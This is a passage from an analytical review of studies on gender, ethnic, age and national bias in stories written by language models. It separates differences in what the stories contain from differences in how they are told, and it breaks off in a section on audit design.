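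The figures in brackets are evidence of how uniform the protagonists are, which few of these studies measure. GPT-3.5's protagonists varied much less than those of human writers on every scale, which suggests general homogenisation. But its heroines varied about as much as its heroes, so these scales show no sign of homogeneity bias against women. This is only weak evidence about how the stories are told, because two stories can have the same average valence and be quite different in phrasing or structure.

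First-person protagonists in GPT-3.5's stories averaged 0.31 for valence, −0.31 for arousal and 0.34 for dominance. They were less positive than male protagonists and less dominant than female protagonists, so grammatical person has at least a small effect. GPT-3.5 tended to write in the third person even when the prompt was in the first or second person, and in those stories it chose male protagonists more often than female ones.

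The gender gaps don't show the effect of the protagonist's gender alone, because GPT-3.5 usually kept the gender that a prompt specified, and prompts about women may differ in other ways from prompts about men. For example, if users posted more prompts about male soldiers than female ones, that would partly explain the male heroes' higher arousal. COMeT infers what a protagonist is like or feels, so its results mostly describe the stories' content.

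Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the verbs and adjectives that the stories themselves applied to the protagonist. The gender gaps were in the same direction, but the order of the point-of-view groups sometimes changed for appearance and intellect. The researchers suspect that different types of story express traits through different sentence structures. That would be a difference in how the stories are told, but they left it for future work.

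### One opening, two pronouns

An earlier study came closer to changing only gender. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave GPT-3 sentences about 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary books. The sentences contained no gendered pronouns, and GPT-3 continued each one five times. It sometimes called the same character "he" in one continuation and "she" in another, and the researchers used these cases to form 7,334 pairs of stories with identical openings.

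Researchers fitted a topic model with 50 topics, then subtracted each topic's average share in stories with masculine main characters from its average share in stories with feminine ones.

| Topic | All stories | Pairs with the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Appearance | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Politics | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | −0.008 | −0.006 |

*A positive number means that the topic was more common with feminine main characters.*

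With 50 topics, the average share is 0.02, so the differences are fairly large. Using identical openings halved the gap for family and cut the gap for politics by more than half, so much of the original difference in those topics probably came from the openings. The gaps for appearance and war barely shrank.

Even the pairs leave some doubt about cause and effect. GPT-3 wrote one token at a time, and a character had no stated gender until the first pronoun or other gendered word. If a story had already moved to a battlefield by then, the setting may have led GPT-3 to write "he", rather than the reverse. A prompt that states the character's gender avoids this problem.

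Lucy and Bamman also scored the verbs and adjectives attached to each main character. Feminine characters scored lower for power and higher for appearance, both in the pairs and overall. The researchers then tried to steer GPT-3 by choosing openings in which the character was the subject of a high-power verb from Sap and colleagues' lexicon. These openings did not raise power scores the way verbs about thinking raised intellect scores, and characters who weren't masculine still had less power than masculine characters in general.

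That result may be due more to the openings than to a stubborn bias. The crowdworkers who built the lexicon judged that 72.8% of the verbs gave the subject more power than the object, so an opening with such a verb is not unusual. The stories could also run to 1,800 tokens, long enough for the effect of one verb to fade.

### Sad events need sad words

A sad event can make a story's tone seem gloomy, just as a happy ending can make it seem cheerful. The tone of "Her grandfather died on Monday. They buried him on Thursday." is flat, even cold, but scoring the passage with a word list would give it a low valence because "died" and "buried" are unhappy words.

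This can create a gap in tone between two groups whose stories a model tells in exactly the same voice. Suppose stories with a death average 0.4 for valence and all other stories average 0.6. If a character dies in 30% of the stories about group A and 10% of those about group B, the groups' averages are

A: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

B: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58

An auditor might report that the model writes about group A in a gloomier tone, when it has only given the group more deaths.

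Settings can have the same effect. *BIASEDTALES-ML* reports that, among one model's stories, those for boys used words like "forest" and "river" more often, and those for girls used words like "kitchen" and "garden" more often. If raters find forests more exciting than kitchens, the boys' stories will score higher on arousal even if the narrator describes both places in the same way. Verb lexicons are even more likely to measure content instead of tone, because a verb usually names the event itself.

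Word lists can also miss differences in tone. "He died", "he passed away" and "he croaked" report the same event with different attitudes, but a list that rates single words would not rate "passed" or "away" as sad. Meanings also shift with time and setting. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) gives the example of "lean", which once suggested weakness and now suggests fitness.

A word-based score is good evidence about tone only when both groups' stories contain the same events. None of the fiction studies here meets that condition, so the valence gap in GPT-3.5's stories could mean either that the model describes heroines more warmly or that nicer things happen to them.

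### When praise is the stereotype

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) shows why higher valence for heroines may not favour them and may even be harmful. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from five ethnic groups and three genders, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that were significantly more frequent for a group than for the default groups, which they took to be White people and men.

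Almost all the descriptions were positive. VADER, a program that combines word ratings into a sentiment score from −1 to 1, gave average scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. None of the top distinguishing words was negative. Yet the distinguishing words for Black people included "strength" and "resilience", those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", and those for nonbinary people were largely about gender itself. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour.

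Such praise is a problem partly because it reduces a group to one quality. It also implies past hardship, since people need resilience only when they have something to withstand. "She passed the exam" and "she beat the odds and passed the exam" are both favourable, but the second presupposes that the odds were against her. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They also point out that in GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women. They suspect an attempt to counter stereotypes, but mentioning independence only for women suggests that it is unusual in a woman.

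A fixed list of stereotypes can miss differences in wording and tone. GPT-3.5's descriptions of White people contained more words from one list of stereotypes about Black people than its descriptions of Black people did, because it called White people "tall" and "athletic" too. The list did not include references to resilience, which appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of Black people.

The researchers also had a model write 30 stories for each of the 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Apart from explicit identity terms, the only words that distinguished stories about the default groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about other groups, especially women of colour, were distinguished by words like "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard". The sample is small, the models are old, and the words can reflect either content or framing. A narrator may call a heroine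 determined because she struggles in the plot, or just as a compliment.

The wording of the prompt affects how often such praise appears. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports the same resilience words in later models' self-descriptions for Black personas, but in fewer of them when the prompt indicated identity through a name or took the form of an interview.

Uniform cheerfulness also makes differences between groups harder to measure. VADER adds up the ratings in a text and converts the total *x* to

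score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

A total of 6 gives a score of 0.84 and a total of 12 gives 0.95, so one text can be twice as positive as another and score only 0.11 higher. When nearly every text scores close to the top of the scale, a small gap between groups doesn't show that the model describes the groups in similar terms.

Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had three small open models write stories of up to ten sentences about one or two characters in 87 everyday places. In the stories with two characters, people constantly cooperated and supported each other, so the researchers added two prompts to make the stories less cheerful. A balanced prompt asked for good and bad experiences, and a negative one asked for conflict or disappointment and discouraged happy resolutions. Another language model listed each character's main traits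 and behaviour, and the researchers counted the ones associated with each group.

| Associations found | Ordinary prompt | Balanced prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 277 | 423 | 524 |
| Men | 167 | 251 | 329 |
| Four ethnic groups, total | 2,559 | 2,577 | 2,639 |
| Four religions, total | 2,987 | 3,030 | 3,151 |

*Results for two-character stories by Llama 3.2 3B.*

The negative prompt nearly doubled the number of gender associations, and women became more strongly linked to words like "frustrated" and "anxious". The totals for ethnicity and religion rose by only 3% and 5%, and the counts for Asian, Middle Eastern and Buddhist characters fell slightly, although Pan and colleagues write that this prompt consistently produced the most associations. The kind of association did change for ethnicity. For example, "struggles to communicate" became more common for Asian characters.

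The counts are only a rough guide to the amount of bias. A concept counted as associated with a group if a statistical test found that its frequency differed between groups and it was more common for that group than for the group where it was *least* common. If a concept appeared in 30, 29, 28 and 10 stories about four ethnic groups, it could count as associated with the first three. Stories about conflict may also contain a wider range of traits, which gives the test more chances to find a difference. Still, the results make it likely that some gender differences don't appear in cheerful stories. Those differences are mainly in content, since the method extracts characters' traits and actions and discards the sentences that describe them.

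### Letters, messages and explanations

Some audits outside fiction measure style separately from content. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write reference letters from short biographies. They swapped names and pronouns to make a male and a female version of each biography. They analysed nouns and adjectives as "lexical content", and formality, positivity and agency as "language style". For each style, they used a classifier to label every sentence, then compared the percentage of formal, positive or agentic sentences in letters for men and women.

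| Style | ChatGPT (6,028 letters) | Alpaca (4,228 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 (0.04) | 3.04 (0.09) |
| Positivity | 5.93 (0.15) | 1.47 (0.05) |
| Agency | 10.47 (0.27) | 8.42 (0.26) |

*Published t statistics. In brackets is the approximate gap in standard deviations, assuming equal numbers of letters for men and women. Positive numbers mean higher scores for men.*

The agency gap is modest but clear in both models. The other gaps are small, and two of them are significant only by the paper's lenient threshold of 0.1. The paper also counts a good deal of content as style. For example, one pair of letters from the same biography describes two different personalities: the woman "is able to collaborate well with others" and the man is "unafraid to speak his mind".

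The shared biography did not prevent this, because the models chose which facts to use and invented others. Wan and colleagues analyzed the invented material separately and found that in ChatGPT's letters for men, it was more formal and more positive than the full letters, while in the letters for women it was less agentic than the full letters. An audit of stories would face the same problem if it gave a model an outline and let it fill in the details.

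The results also don't transfer directly to fiction. ChatGPT's letters were more positive about men, while GPT-3.5's stories were more positive about women. Stereotypes could explain both, since praise in a letter is for professional merit, while praise in a story can be for kindness or beauty.

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, tested messages written *to* men and women. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote short texts for or against fossil fuels, aimed at different genders and ages. The main experiment also varied the theme and the American region, which gave 440 messages per model. Islam scored word choice, style and persuasive force separately. One part of persuasive force was certainty:

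certainty = (*C* − *H*) / (*C* + *H*)

*C* is the number of confident words, such as "will" and "must", and *H* is the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". A message with three confident words and one hedge scores 0.5.

All three models used more certain language in messages to men. GPT-4o's averages were −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the gap was roughly 0.3 standard deviations in each model. "You will save money" and "you might save money" make the same point with different degrees of certainty, so this is better evidence of a difference in manner than most of the results above. The results for formality were less consistent. Only Llama showed a significant gap, and it wrote more formally to women, whereas the reference letters were more formal about men.

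The same study measured agency with the film researchers' verb lexicon, and the gap was significant only for GPT-4o. That measure looks unreliable here because the software apparently counted some nouns as verbs. In the printed examples of messages with top agency scores, the highlighted words include "waves", "trips" and "storms", all used as nouns.

Certainty might be hard to measure in stories. Most narrators report past events, so words like "will" and "must" tend to appear in dialogue, where they reflect the speaker. A narrator's "perhaps" or "seemed" may express doubt, but it may also reflect one character's limited view.

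*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) controlled content more tightly. Five models had to explain a decision given in the prompt, such as rejecting a job applicant. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, mostly signalled by a name. Across 400 pairs, the explanations differed on average by 30 words in length, 2.0 school grades in reading level and 0.36 on VADER's sentiment scale.

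These figures are absolute differences, which ignore which group scored higher, so they may suggest more bias than there is. Suppose the explanation for a woman is two grades harder than the man's in one pair and two grades easier in the next. The average absolute difference is two grades, though neither gender is at a disadvantage overall. Any change to a prompt can also alter a model's wording, so even two names from the same group would probably produce a gap above zero.

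Veldanda also reports the signed averages, which are mostly small. Explanations for women were 0.46 grades easier to read than those for men, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the sentiment gap was 0.01. A few gaps had a consistent direction. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, though only 40 pairs compared religions. So even with the decision fixed, the models seem to write more for some groups than for others, but there is little evidence of a consistent difference in tone.

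### The character, the reader and the user

In these studies, the demographic label can describe different people. In GPT-3.5's Reddit stories, it describes the character, a woman or a man. In Islam's messages and in the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues analysed, it describes the intended reader or listener. A model may also adapt its style to the user who writes the prompt.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied that third case. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version used features that linguists have found to be more common in women's writing: hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" instead of "I". The other was direct and neutral. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts still described the same task.

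Four models then answered both versions. Prompts with features associated with women generally got answers with shorter words and easier sentences, most consistently for emails and job applications. GPT-4's answers to these prompts were also less formal for all three kinds of document, as measured by the parts-of-speech formula. The answers did not differ in politeness, even though one set of prompts was far more polite. In a further test, the researchers told GPT-4 to sign off with a typically male or female name, and the name had virtually no effect on style.

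The models' style is unlikely to come entirely from directly copying the style of the prompt. Van Koevering and Field found that a prompt's score on a measure explained at most 34% of the variation in the answers' scores on the same measure, and usually much less. A model could still be picking up a prompt's casual tone in ways that these measures miss.

None of these studies tested whether the user's phrasing affects stories in the same way. If it does, logs of real conversations could be misleading. Suppose women ask for more stories about girls than men do and also phrase their requests more softly. The stories about girls would then be plainer on average, even if the model wrote identically about girls and boys when requests were phrased the same way.

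Most audits of fiction use matched prompts, so differences in phrasing can't explain differences between the stories. But a blunt command such as "Write a 30-word story about an Asian American woman" is only one way of asking. An auditor could write each request in both a direct and a tentative style, and vary the character's gender within each style. If stories about heroines were plainer than stories about heroes in both styles, the character's gender would be the cause. If the plainness depended on the phrasing instead, the model would be responding to how the user asked.

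## Evidence from plot, character roles and point of view

Scores for wording and tone measure little of a story's larger structure, such as who solves the central problem, when the climax comes or whose thoughts the reader can follow. Researchers have begun to study these features in generated stories, but most of their results concern plots and roles, which are part of a story's content. Many of the studies also compare models with human writers rather than one group of characters with another. There is hardly any evidence on point of view.

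### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers wanted to know whether a model trained largely on Anglo-American text could write stories that suited other countries. In January 2025 they sent gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story", and repeated it with "American" replaced by the adjectives for 235 other countries and territories. They collected 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all, and later added 50 with no nationality in the prompt. They included the word "potential" because without it the model had often summarised existing novels.

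Most of the stories they read had the same plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town or village and finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions or faces a threat such as a drought or a property developer. She organises a festival or other community event, and the town recovers. In the American version, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city and decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, a girl meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In one story for Ghana, the young people care more about smartphones and the city than about their heritage, so the protagonist teaches everyone traditional dances. The stories contain almost no romance, and serious conflicts stay in the background.

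Research on bias usually concerns associations, such as a model making most programmers men or putting a fjord in every Norwegian story. Rettberg and Wigers argue that a shared plot is a separate kind of bias. A model could get every name, dish and landscape right and still write the same story for every country. They suspect that the plot is largely American. It resembles the plots of Hallmark's sentimental American television films, but without the romance. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of those films, in which 40% of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up. Rettberg and Wigers warn that if people around the world write with the help of such models, their storytelling could lose some of its diversity.

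This is a good argument for looking beyond surface stereotypes, but the evidence that one plot dominates everywhere is weaker than one would expect from the number of stories. Rettberg read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely and sampled many others, and colleagues read stories for countries they knew. The computer analyses counted words and scored sentiment but did not identify plots. Rettberg and Wigers noticed little new after the first ten stories for each country, so their reading may well be representative, but they don't report how many stories follow the plot.

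They also ask whether the prompt caused the sameness. Asking for a "Norwegian story" encourages the model to write about Norwegian heritage, so it isn't surprising if heritage resolves the plot. The 50 stories whose prompt named no nationality would be a useful check, because that prompt doesn't suggest a nation or its traditions.

### When a shared plot becomes group bias

If a model uses the same plot for every country, it is homogenising stories in general. This is a bias against particular groups only if the plot suits some groups worse than others, or if the model follows it more rigidly for some groups.

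Rettberg and Wigers have some evidence that the plot of returning home and organising a festival suits some countries worse than others. The best-known Norwegian folktales are about Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", who leaves his family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom. He never considers returning to his village or organising a festival there. A plot familiar to American viewers may therefore be foreign to Norwegian tradition. However, this compares the generated Norwegian stories with old folktales and the generated American ones with recent television. Norwegian television may have plenty of homecomings, and many American stories are about leaving a small town for good. A fair test would compare each country's generated stories with the same kind of human stories from that country.

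*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026) tried something similar within India. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short texts in three traditions: the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. Rathore used sentence embeddings to compare these texts with 42 authentic passages in English. For each tradition, the generated texts had an average similarity of 0.55–0.66 to passages from their own tradition and 0.41–0.56 to passages from the other two, so the models did distinguish between the traditions.

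Rathore nevertheless found partial homogenisation, because the models' texts for different traditions also resembled each other, with similarities of 0.52 to 0.66. These scores are hard to interpret because Rathore averaged the embeddings for each tradition before comparing them, which cancels out differences between individual texts and raises the scores. The embeddings also reflect more than plot, including names such as "Pabuji". When Rathore wrote the prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali instead of English, similarity to the authentic passages fell by 0.11 for the Tamil tradition and by about 0.27 for the other two. Speakers of those languages may get less faithful stories, but if the models answered in the language of the prompt, an encoder trained mainly on English would probably give their texts low scores however faithful they were.

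Whether the model sticks to the plot more rigidly for some countries is an open question, though the titles allow a crude comparison. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 had the title "The Whispering Pines". Of the 50 American ones, 14 were called "The Last Train Home" and two "The Last Train to Maplewood". The chance that two random stories for the same country share a title is therefore at least

Norway: (20 × 19) / (50 × 49) = 15.5%

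United States: (14 × 13 + 2 × 1) / (50 × 49) = 7.5%

The Norwegian stories are more uniform by this measure. Two countries are far too few to support a general claim, and stories with the same title can have different plots. But the dataset is public, so a researcher could label the plot of every story and repeat the calculation for all 236 countries.

The plots also differ. In some of the Indian stories, the protagonist wants to leave the village to get an education, although in many of these she later returns. The American stories have no supernatural elements, which are common elsewhere.

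The Palestinian and Israeli stories contrast most sharply. In the Palestinian stories, the conflict is often present and remains unresolved, and in one of them Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men. In the Israeli stories, war is usually distant, and the opponents are vague figures such as masked vandals or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. Rettberg and Wigers think this blandness probably comes both from deliberate censorship, through filtered training data and safety training, and from the model's tendency to write like the average of the texts it learned from. The model seems to have treated the conflict as military in the Palestinian stories and as hostility from individuals in the Israeli ones. The stories therefore differ by group in their events, and arguably in their framing, though this evidence comes from close reading, without counts.

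### Who solves the problem and who helps

Studies of character roles compare groups more directly. For *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 500-word stories about 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking, making friends and career growth. The prompts requested stories "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person", and each model answered every prompt three times, which gave 594 stories. Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded whether the central problem in each story was solved mainly by the protagonist, mainly by someone else, or by both equally. It also recorded whether anyone gave the protagonist substantial help and, if so, whether the helper was younger, older or about the same age.

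| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist solves the problem | 58 / 58 | 48 / 47 | 64 / 33 | 57 / 46 |
| Help from another generation | 25 / 41 | 48 / 76 | 19 / 50 | 30 / 55 |
| Help from someone of similar age | 31 / 8 | 32 / 0 | 26 / 17 | about 30 / 8 |

*Percentage of stories about younger / older adults. The figures for help leave out stories in which the helper's age was unclear.*

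Overall, older protagonists solved the problem less often than younger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. It came entirely from Llama, a 2024 model and the oldest of the three. Llama's gap is probably real, because it would be about twice its standard error even if the model's three answers to each prompt were near copies, leaving only 22 independent stories per age group. Protagonists in stories for "a person" solved their problems 68% of the time, more often than either age group, so mentioning youth may also make a model write a more dependent character.

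Older and younger protagonists got help about equally often (63% and about 60%). Llama was the only model that gave older protagonists more help overall (67% compared with 45%). Older protagonists were more likely to get help from another generation (55% compared with 30%), but this is weak evidence that models portray older people as dependent. The typical older protagonist was 72, and nearly everyone who might help a 72-year-old is younger. The typical younger protagonist was 23 and could get help from friends as well as elders. All three models rarely showed older people helping each other, and GPT-5 never did. This narrow view of later life is a bias in the stories' content, because it concerns who appears and what they do.

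Sojib and colleagues also read many of the stories and found something closer to bias in how they are told. The sentence in their title comes from one of Llama's stories. Margaret wants a career change, as a younger woman might, but the phrase "despite her age" makes this seem surprising. In another story, an older man receives an innovation award, and the narrator contrasts it with the retirement plaque he might have expected. The researchers didn't count such phrases, so it is unclear how often the models framed older people's achievements this way.

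In some stories, help turns into control. A daughter renovates her father's home for his safety without letting him decide, and a smart refrigerator locks its protein drawer to protect its owner. Both are plot events, though a narrator could present either one as kind or sinister.

The researchers acknowledge that the prompt is a weakness of the study. A story "for an older adult" could mean a story for an older reader. If a model associated such readers with needing help with online banking, it might include a patient grandson to explain it. The researchers didn't tell Claude, which coded the stories, which prompt had produced each one, but the protagonist's age was usually obvious. If Claude associates older people with needing help, it may have been more likely to code a joint effort as a rescue. Whether researchers can trust such machine coding depends partly on how they validate it.

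In the same study, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. The researchers give no comparable figure for younger protagonists, so this uniformity doesn't establish homogeneity bias, but it would be easy to compare the two groups.

An earlier study, *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (Lim and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024), found a similar pattern in stories by GPT-4. Heroines more often had a mentor and other characters who helped at crucial points, while heroes more often faced challenges alone. The prompts included "Write me a story about Rebecca" and one in which Rebecca and John find a mysterious object in their attic. Lim and Pérez-Ortiz repeated each experiment ten times and read the stories for recurring themes.

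Lim and Pérez-Ortiz give no counts, and with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Suppose seven of ten heroines had mentors, compared with four of ten heroes. If gender made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time. The readers also knew each character's gender, which may have affected whom they saw as a mentor. They judged the stories less biased than GPT-4's answers to other tasks, such as assigning words like "salary" and "wedding" to John or Rebecca. The difference is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a larger study. Like the earlier evidence, it concerns the cast of characters and their roles.

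### Fairy tales and film plots as baselines

A model that gives heroines weaker roles may just be repeating a pattern that people have written for centuries. Researchers need comparable measurements of human stories to know whether the model exaggerates that pattern.

Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, developed a way of taking such measurements and tried it on 278 fairy tales from several cultures. Their software finds the main characters and their genders, then lists the verbs that describe what each character does or undergoes. It estimates which events happened first and arranges them in a chain. A heroine's chain might be "weep, clean, marry" and a hero's "leave, fight, marry". The researchers grouped the verbs into types, including domestic work, crying, battle and killing, and compared the genders by an odds ratio:

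odds ratio = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*)

For killing, *a* is the number of men's events that involve killing and *b* is the number of men's other events. *c* and *d* are the same numbers for women. If killing made up 12 of men's 600 events and 3 of women's 400, the ratio would be (12/588) / (3/397), or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The researchers added a small correction for events that never happened to one gender, and recalculated each ratio on 1,000 random resamples of the tales to see how much it might vary by chance.

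To study order, they divided each character's chain of events into a beginning, middle and end and compared the genders within each part. They also compared what came just before and after a given type of event. Men and women differed in the events they took part in and in the order of those events. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* likewise reports that chains of events consistently portray women as weak and men as powerful or brutal.

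Toro Isaza and colleagues measured the order in which events happen in the tale, not the order in which the narrator tells them. If a tale opened with a wedding and then went back to the bride's childhood, the software is meant to put the childhood first. The difference hardly matters for fairy tales, which mostly tell events in sequence. But it means that the result is about content, and that this method could not detect a model that used more flashbacks for one group than another.

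The software is public, but nobody seems to have used it to compare generated stories with human ones. Such a comparison could change how researchers interpret a gap in generated stories. In Huang and colleagues' data, for example, heroines differed from heroes in the same ways in GPT-3.5's stories and in human ones, so the bias did not begin with the model. Old fairy tales would be a poor baseline, however, because a modern model could be less biased than the Brothers Grimm's tales and still be more biased than recent children's books.

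Pace is easier to classify as manner, and Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured it in film plots in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* They collected Wikipedia synopses of films and had GPT-4 write new ones from the same genres and opening situations, with the names changed. In 440 synopses, trained readers marked the sentences containing five turning points, from the opening opportunity to the climax, and chose one of seven arcs to describe how the protagonist's fortunes rose and fell.

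The position of a turning point is its sentence number divided by the total number of sentences, so a climax in sentence 30 of 40 has a position of 0.75. GPT-4 placed the early turning points about where people did, but its major setbacks and climaxes came sooner. It also avoided unhappy arcs:

| Arc | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
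| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's synopses used the same arc, in which a character falls into trouble and gets out again. This shows that the 2023 model's plots were often alike in general, but Tian and colleagues did not compare groups of characters. Researchers could use their measure of pace to test, for example, whether the climax comes sooner in stories about women or whether a narrator hurries through some groups' setbacks.

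### StoryScope

The most detailed instrument for measuring narrative choices comes from research on telling human fiction from AI fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) started with 10,272 published short stories by people. One model inferred a writing prompt from each story, and five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the prompts. This produced 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words.

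The researchers wanted a list of specific questions that a model could answer about any story, so they set aside 600 other stories, six for each of 100 prompts. GPT-5.1 summarised each one under ten headings: agents, social networks, events, plot, structure, setting, time, revelation, perspective and style. These summaries removed most of the original wording. GPT-5.1 then compared the summaries of stories written from the same prompt and turned the differences into questions with a fixed set of possible answers. For example, one question is how often the narrative jumps across time, on a scale from 1 to 5, and another is whether the ending results from the protagonist's choices, outside events or both. Three rounds of this produced 408 questions, and merging near-duplicates left 304. Gemini 3 Flash then answered all 304 for each of the 61,608 stories.

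The researchers trained a classifier on these answers to distinguish human stories from AI stories. It achieved an F1 score of 93.2% without the questions about style. (F1 combines the share of stories of a given kind that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, here averaged over human and AI stories.) When the researchers edited 278 of Gemini's stories to remove clichés and overblown prose, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The classifier was therefore responding to something other than phrasing.

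| Narrative choice | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the ending | 46% | 69% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 38% | 81% |
| The narrator names emotions directly | 29% | 8% |

People also used more flashbacks and other jumps in time. Their stories varied more, and were about a fifth farther from the human average than AI stories were from their own model's average. This is partly to be expected, since many different people wrote the human stories.

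All these comparisons are between authors, so *StoryScope* has no findings on demographic bias, but its method could be used to audit a model for it. A researcher could give the model the same prompts, changing only the protagonist's demographic group, and have another model answer the questions about each story. Comparing the average answers would show whether the model narrated the groups differently, and comparing the spread of answers would show whether it told some groups' stories more uniformly.

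The existing questions might miss important differences, though, because GPT-5.1 chose them to distinguish authors. If every author tended to give women less control over the ending, a question about that would not help tell authors apart. An audit should therefore repeat the search for questions by comparing stories about different groups. It must also account for chance, since testing 304 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 15 false positives even if there were no bias.

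Leaving out style also doesn't separate how a story is told from what it says. Russell and colleagues use the term "narrative features" for both. Whether the protagonist brings about the ending is part of the plot, while jumps in time and comments by the narrator are part of the telling. An auditor would need to sort the questions into these two groups before drawing any conclusion about biased narration.

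### Whose thoughts the reader sees

No published study appears to measure whether language models use different focalization, shares of dialogue or orders of events for different demographic groups. This is a large gap, given how many researchers have audited generated stories. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of gender in animal stories, observes that researchers often use stories to test for bias without being mainly interested in narrative form, which may partly explain the gap. Even Muthukumarana and colleagues, who had nearly 63,000 matched stories, examined which words the models emphasised and not how the models structured the narration.

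The closest evidence comes from *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026), a small South African study in which ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot continued two story openings. In one, a character gets out of bed. In the other, the character collects a school-leaving certificate and can't wait to tell the family. The researchers used 12 names suggesting different ethnic groups and genders, which gave 96 stories. They read the stories for patterns and concluded that women "have rich interior lives, while men make plans", and that Black characters face hardship while white characters act. For example, Nompilo Tshuma lived in a poor area and her family had made sacrifices for her, whereas Schalk, an Afrikaner man, had a bursary and an engineering society to join.

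If the stories about women did describe more of their inner lives, that could be a bias in focalization. But the names make it hard to separate gender from ethnicity. McKenna and Tshuma describe six names as male and three as female, and the other three could be either. Half of the male names are Afrikaner, while none of the female names are. If the chatbots gave plans mainly to white characters, men would seem to have more plans even if gender made no difference. There were also only eight stories for each name, and the researchers call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

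Plans are a kind of thought, so "She hoped to make her mother proud" and "he meant to join the engineering society" both report what a character is thinking. They differ in what the characters think about, which is content. To show a bias in focalization, a study would have to find that narrators reported women's thoughts and feelings more often than men's, or that they described men from the outside more often than women.

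Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER in the Machine*, measured something closer to this. They classified the protagonists of 4,400 generated and 200 human stories by eight pairs of opposites from literary theory. One pair, transparency and opacity, describes whether the story makes the character's inner life clear. They compared models, genres and human writers, but not demographic groups. Their measure is probably too coarse for comparing groups, because models and people both made their protagonists overwhelmingly transparent. A story that reveals the heroine's every thought and one that reveals the hero's thoughts only at turning points could both count as transparent. Transparency also isn't the same as focalization, since an all-knowing narrator can make a character's feelings clear without confining the reader to that character's view.

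Grammatical person is an even poorer measure of point of view. Huang and colleagues separated first-person from third-person stories, but a third-person narrator can report a character's thoughts throughout or not at all.

Two passages quoted by Rettberg and Wigers show what a difference in focalization might look like. In a Palestinian story, Amal watches soldiers surround some young men and feels "a knot tighten in her stomach". In an Israeli story, "reports of violence in the city began to trickle in". The reader sees the violence through Amal's eyes in the first story and hears of it at a distance in the second. But the events also differ, since the Israeli character isn't there to see the violence. Two passages are also too few to show how either group's stories are typically told.

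Plot events can also distort measures that seem to capture only how a story is told. One such measure is the share of dialogue, which is the number of words inside quotation marks divided by the total. *StoryScope* includes the balance between dialogue and narration among its features, and found that people wrote relatively more dialogue than models did. If heroines have more mentors and helpers, as Lim and Pérez-Ortiz suggest, their stories would probably contain more conversation. A hero who is alone would have nobody to talk to, and the narrator might describe his thoughts instead. An auditor could then find more dialogue for women and more interior thought for men simply because the model gave the women more companions.

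## How to design an audit that separates manner from content

An auditor can specify part of the content before the model writes, remove content from the finished stories, or choose measures that depend on content as little as possible. Some content still affects the results with each method, though at different points.

| Method | How it works | How content still gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the topic | Every prompt names the same subject | The model invents different events |
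| Fixing the plot | Every prompt lists the same events | The model invents details between the events |
| Masking | Software removes names, identity words or topic words | Other words still reveal the group or the subject |
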